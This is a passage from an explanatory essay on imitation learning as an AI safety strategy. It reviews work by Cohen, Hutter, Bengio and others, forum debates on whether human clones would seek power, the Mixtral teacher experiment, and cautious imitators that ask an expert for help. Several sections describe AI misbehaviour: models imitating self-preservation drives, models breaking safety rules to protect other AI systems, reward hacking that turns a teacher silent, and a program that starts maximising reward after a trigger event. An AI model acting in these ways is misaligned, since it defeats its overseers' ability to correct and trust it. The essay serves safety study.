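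They also doubt that the subagent could survive training. The network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do, and the subagent's only useful job during training is to approve that prediction every time. A constant could do the same job, so training would tend to put the subagent's parameters to better use. The subagent couldn't easily prevent this, because choosing whether to approve a prediction gives it very little control over how training adjusts a large number of parameters.

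The two parts might share parameters, in which case training couldn't simply remove one of them. Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to fade even then. They compare this to a network that can identify both pictures and music, which would gradually lose its ability to identify music if further training used only pictures. They admit that this argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive, and they offer no experiments to support it.

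### Unwilling or unable?

Critics of the preprint focused on its premises about humans. When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted it on an online forum, Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak. He wrote that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do with that ability. Grilo answered that people gain power gradually and most stop wanting more at some point, so a good imitator would stop too. Barnett thought people stop mainly because they have to. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

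Barnett expects imitators to be safe because they won't have godlike powers, which is a different reason from their having human motives. The distinction matters if developers run a million copies of a clone at high speed, because together the copies might be able to do things that no person could. Human history is then weak evidence about whether they will. It is also unclear what accurate imitation would mean, because no demonstration shows a human in that position. Like any clone given unfamiliar inputs, the copies could do something that no human would.

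Two points partly support Grilo's side, though. Before reaching such a position, the clone would probably pass through more familiar situations, such as a chance to break into a bank's computers, and the data do show how people behave in those. The premise about extinction also looks stronger than the one about control, since even people who want power over others seldom want everyone dead.

Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want that, or at least want a large share of humanity dead. Grilo replied that such groups won't be the ones training the most powerful models. But a model trained on everybody's writing is also trained on theirs. If one person in a million would take some disastrous step when given the chance, a clone that samples from the human distribution would take it about once in a million chances, and a widely used model could get that many chances in a day.

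### Human drives in human text

An imitator may also reproduce human motives that people don't want in a machine. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training on human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They think later training on people's approval makes this worse, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, since protecting them doesn't help with the user's task. Current models have also had other kinds of training, so neither paper can show that imitation is the cause.

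Cohen also co-wrote *Safety from Honesty*. The two positions are compatible, because a clone that resists being switched off, as a frightened person might, would be a bad product even if the imitation were accurate, but it would still be unlikely to wipe out humanity.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that predicts facts instead of imitating people. Its training data would record most human text as "this person wrote that…", so that the system treats a statement as evidence about the world and about its author. Developers could then ask it whether something is true rather than what a person would say. During training, the consequences of its predictions would not affect how it is updated. They are trying to get the direct translator described earlier, not the human simulator. They specify what converting the text has to achieve, but they don't yet have a complete algorithm for it.

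### What stopping at imitation costs

A hospital would like better decisions than its doctors make, but nobody can demonstrate a cure that hasn't been found. A clone can remove its expert's random errors, but it can't find a treatment that no expert would try. A system could instead infer the expert's objective and search for the best way to achieve it, but the harder it searches, the more harm an error in the objective causes.

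Suppose a clone of the hospital's doctors drafts treatment plans. Of every 1,000 drafts, 900 are ordinary, 99 are excellent and one contains a dangerous combination of drugs. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −10. The hospital has inferred a reward that is right about the ordinary and excellent plans but gives the dangerous one a 2. The system writes some number of independent drafts and picks the one with the highest inferred reward:

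| Number of drafts | Chance of picking a dangerous plan | Average inferred reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.10 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −5.96 |

With one draft, the system is the clone, and the error in the reward hardly matters. Choosing from ten drafts is much better than imitation. Choosing from 1,000 is disastrous, even though the inferred reward is wrong about only one draft in a thousand and the average the hospital sees would keep rising. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study by Leo Gao and others that found a similar pattern. As a system moved further from its original behaviour to increase a stand-in reward, the real reward rose and then fell.

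### Does an imitator stay one after further training?

Developers of language models usually start with a model that imitates people, then train it to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's probabilities and the original's. It is large if the new model is likely to do something terrible that the original would hardly ever do.

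Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show why this may not be enough. The log loss heavily penalises a clone for giving too little probability to something the expert does, but barely penalises it for giving a little probability to something the expert never does. In new situations, a careful imitator should therefore leave some probability on the many actions it can't rule out. Training on a reward can then shift the clone towards whichever of these actions gets the highest reward.

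The proof uses an ideal imitator that gives a starting weight to every program that could describe the expert, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Any such program can be altered by adding the instruction "when a certain event happens for the first time, start maximising the reward". The two programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before the event can distinguish them. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore incurs a total penalty of only ln 2²⁰, or about 14, over the rest of its existence. More training data helps only by making first-time events harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly.

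They looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher in conversation with a student, played by another copy. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by a separate model. The researchers limited the total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

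A limit of 10 would allow a teacher to always behave in a way that the original model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the original model probably gave this simple pattern too high a probability, as the theory predicts. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original teacher over the one with a limit of 10 in 85% of cases, and the one with a limit of 10 over the one with a limit of 20 in 82%.

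Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, because most of the teacher's measured divergence from the imitator came at the start, when it switched to silence. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theory concerns policies that are simple because they maximise reward, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. But the experiment does show that a model can stay close to an imitator by the usual measure and still stop behaving like the people being imitated.

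### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the expert is to take each action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It uses the leftover probability to ask the expert. For example, with three plausible models of a doctor:

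| | Treat | Don't treat |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |
| Model C | 20% | 80% |
| What the imitator does by itself | 20% | 10% |

The imitator asks the doctor in the remaining 70% of cases. If all three models agreed, it would never ask. As long as the right model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the doctor is to take it, so it never does anything the doctor would never do.

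A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models in the set, which makes the imitator safer but leads to more questions. The chance that the right model ever drops out of the set is at most α divided by its initial weight.

In a simulated example, the expert recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the expert. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

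Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less often over time, but the guarantee is very loose. With the travel agency's settings and equal starting weights, the limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The method also requires the right model to be among those considered, which they say is often unrealistic. It could fail for the chest-pain patients once the virus is spreading. If the files don't mention the virus, every model that fits the old decisions predicts "treat", so the models don't disagree and the imitator doesn't ask.

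Christiano raised another problem in the discussion of Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Suppose that at every decision, one model's prediction differs from all the others. The outlier is usually wrong, but once, at an unknown time, it is the only one that is right, and following the others would be catastrophic. The imitator therefore has to ask the expert every time, and each answer normally eliminates only one model. The number of questions could be as large as one divided by the right model's starting weight, which would be astronomical for a realistic model of a person.

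Vanessa Kosoy suggested asking the expert only when the leading answer's weight exceeds its rival's by less than ε, an upper bound on the dangerous models' total weight. If the right model has weight at least δ, the number of questions is roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano accepted this for experts who always give the same answer to the same input, but thought that ε/δ could easily be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen is more hopeful. He expects the right model to be simpler than a dangerous one, which has to predict what the human would do and also determine when to betray them. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler to specify than the whole.

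### Limited optimisation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the starting point for training on a reward. Since the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, a system within a certain divergence of it is also within that divergence of the real expert. This closes the loophole in the usual penalty, provided the right model stays in the set. But nobody knows how to build a practical version for large language models, and the system would sometimes have to stop and ask. Staying close to human behaviour would also limit how far the system could surpass people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect it to be somewhat superhuman at best.

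Another compromise is *process-based* reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for proposing actions that an overseer approves of, rather than for their results. The hospital's senior doctors might score a treatment plan before anyone follows it. The system could then propose plans that no doctor would have thought of, as long as the doctors could recognise them as good. In a forum comment, Cohen partly agreed that this has about the same risks as imitation and could be more competitive. He added that if the overseer discusses a proposal with a large group of people or AI assistants before scoring it, the proposal has already had effects in the world. The system could then learn to influence the discussion.
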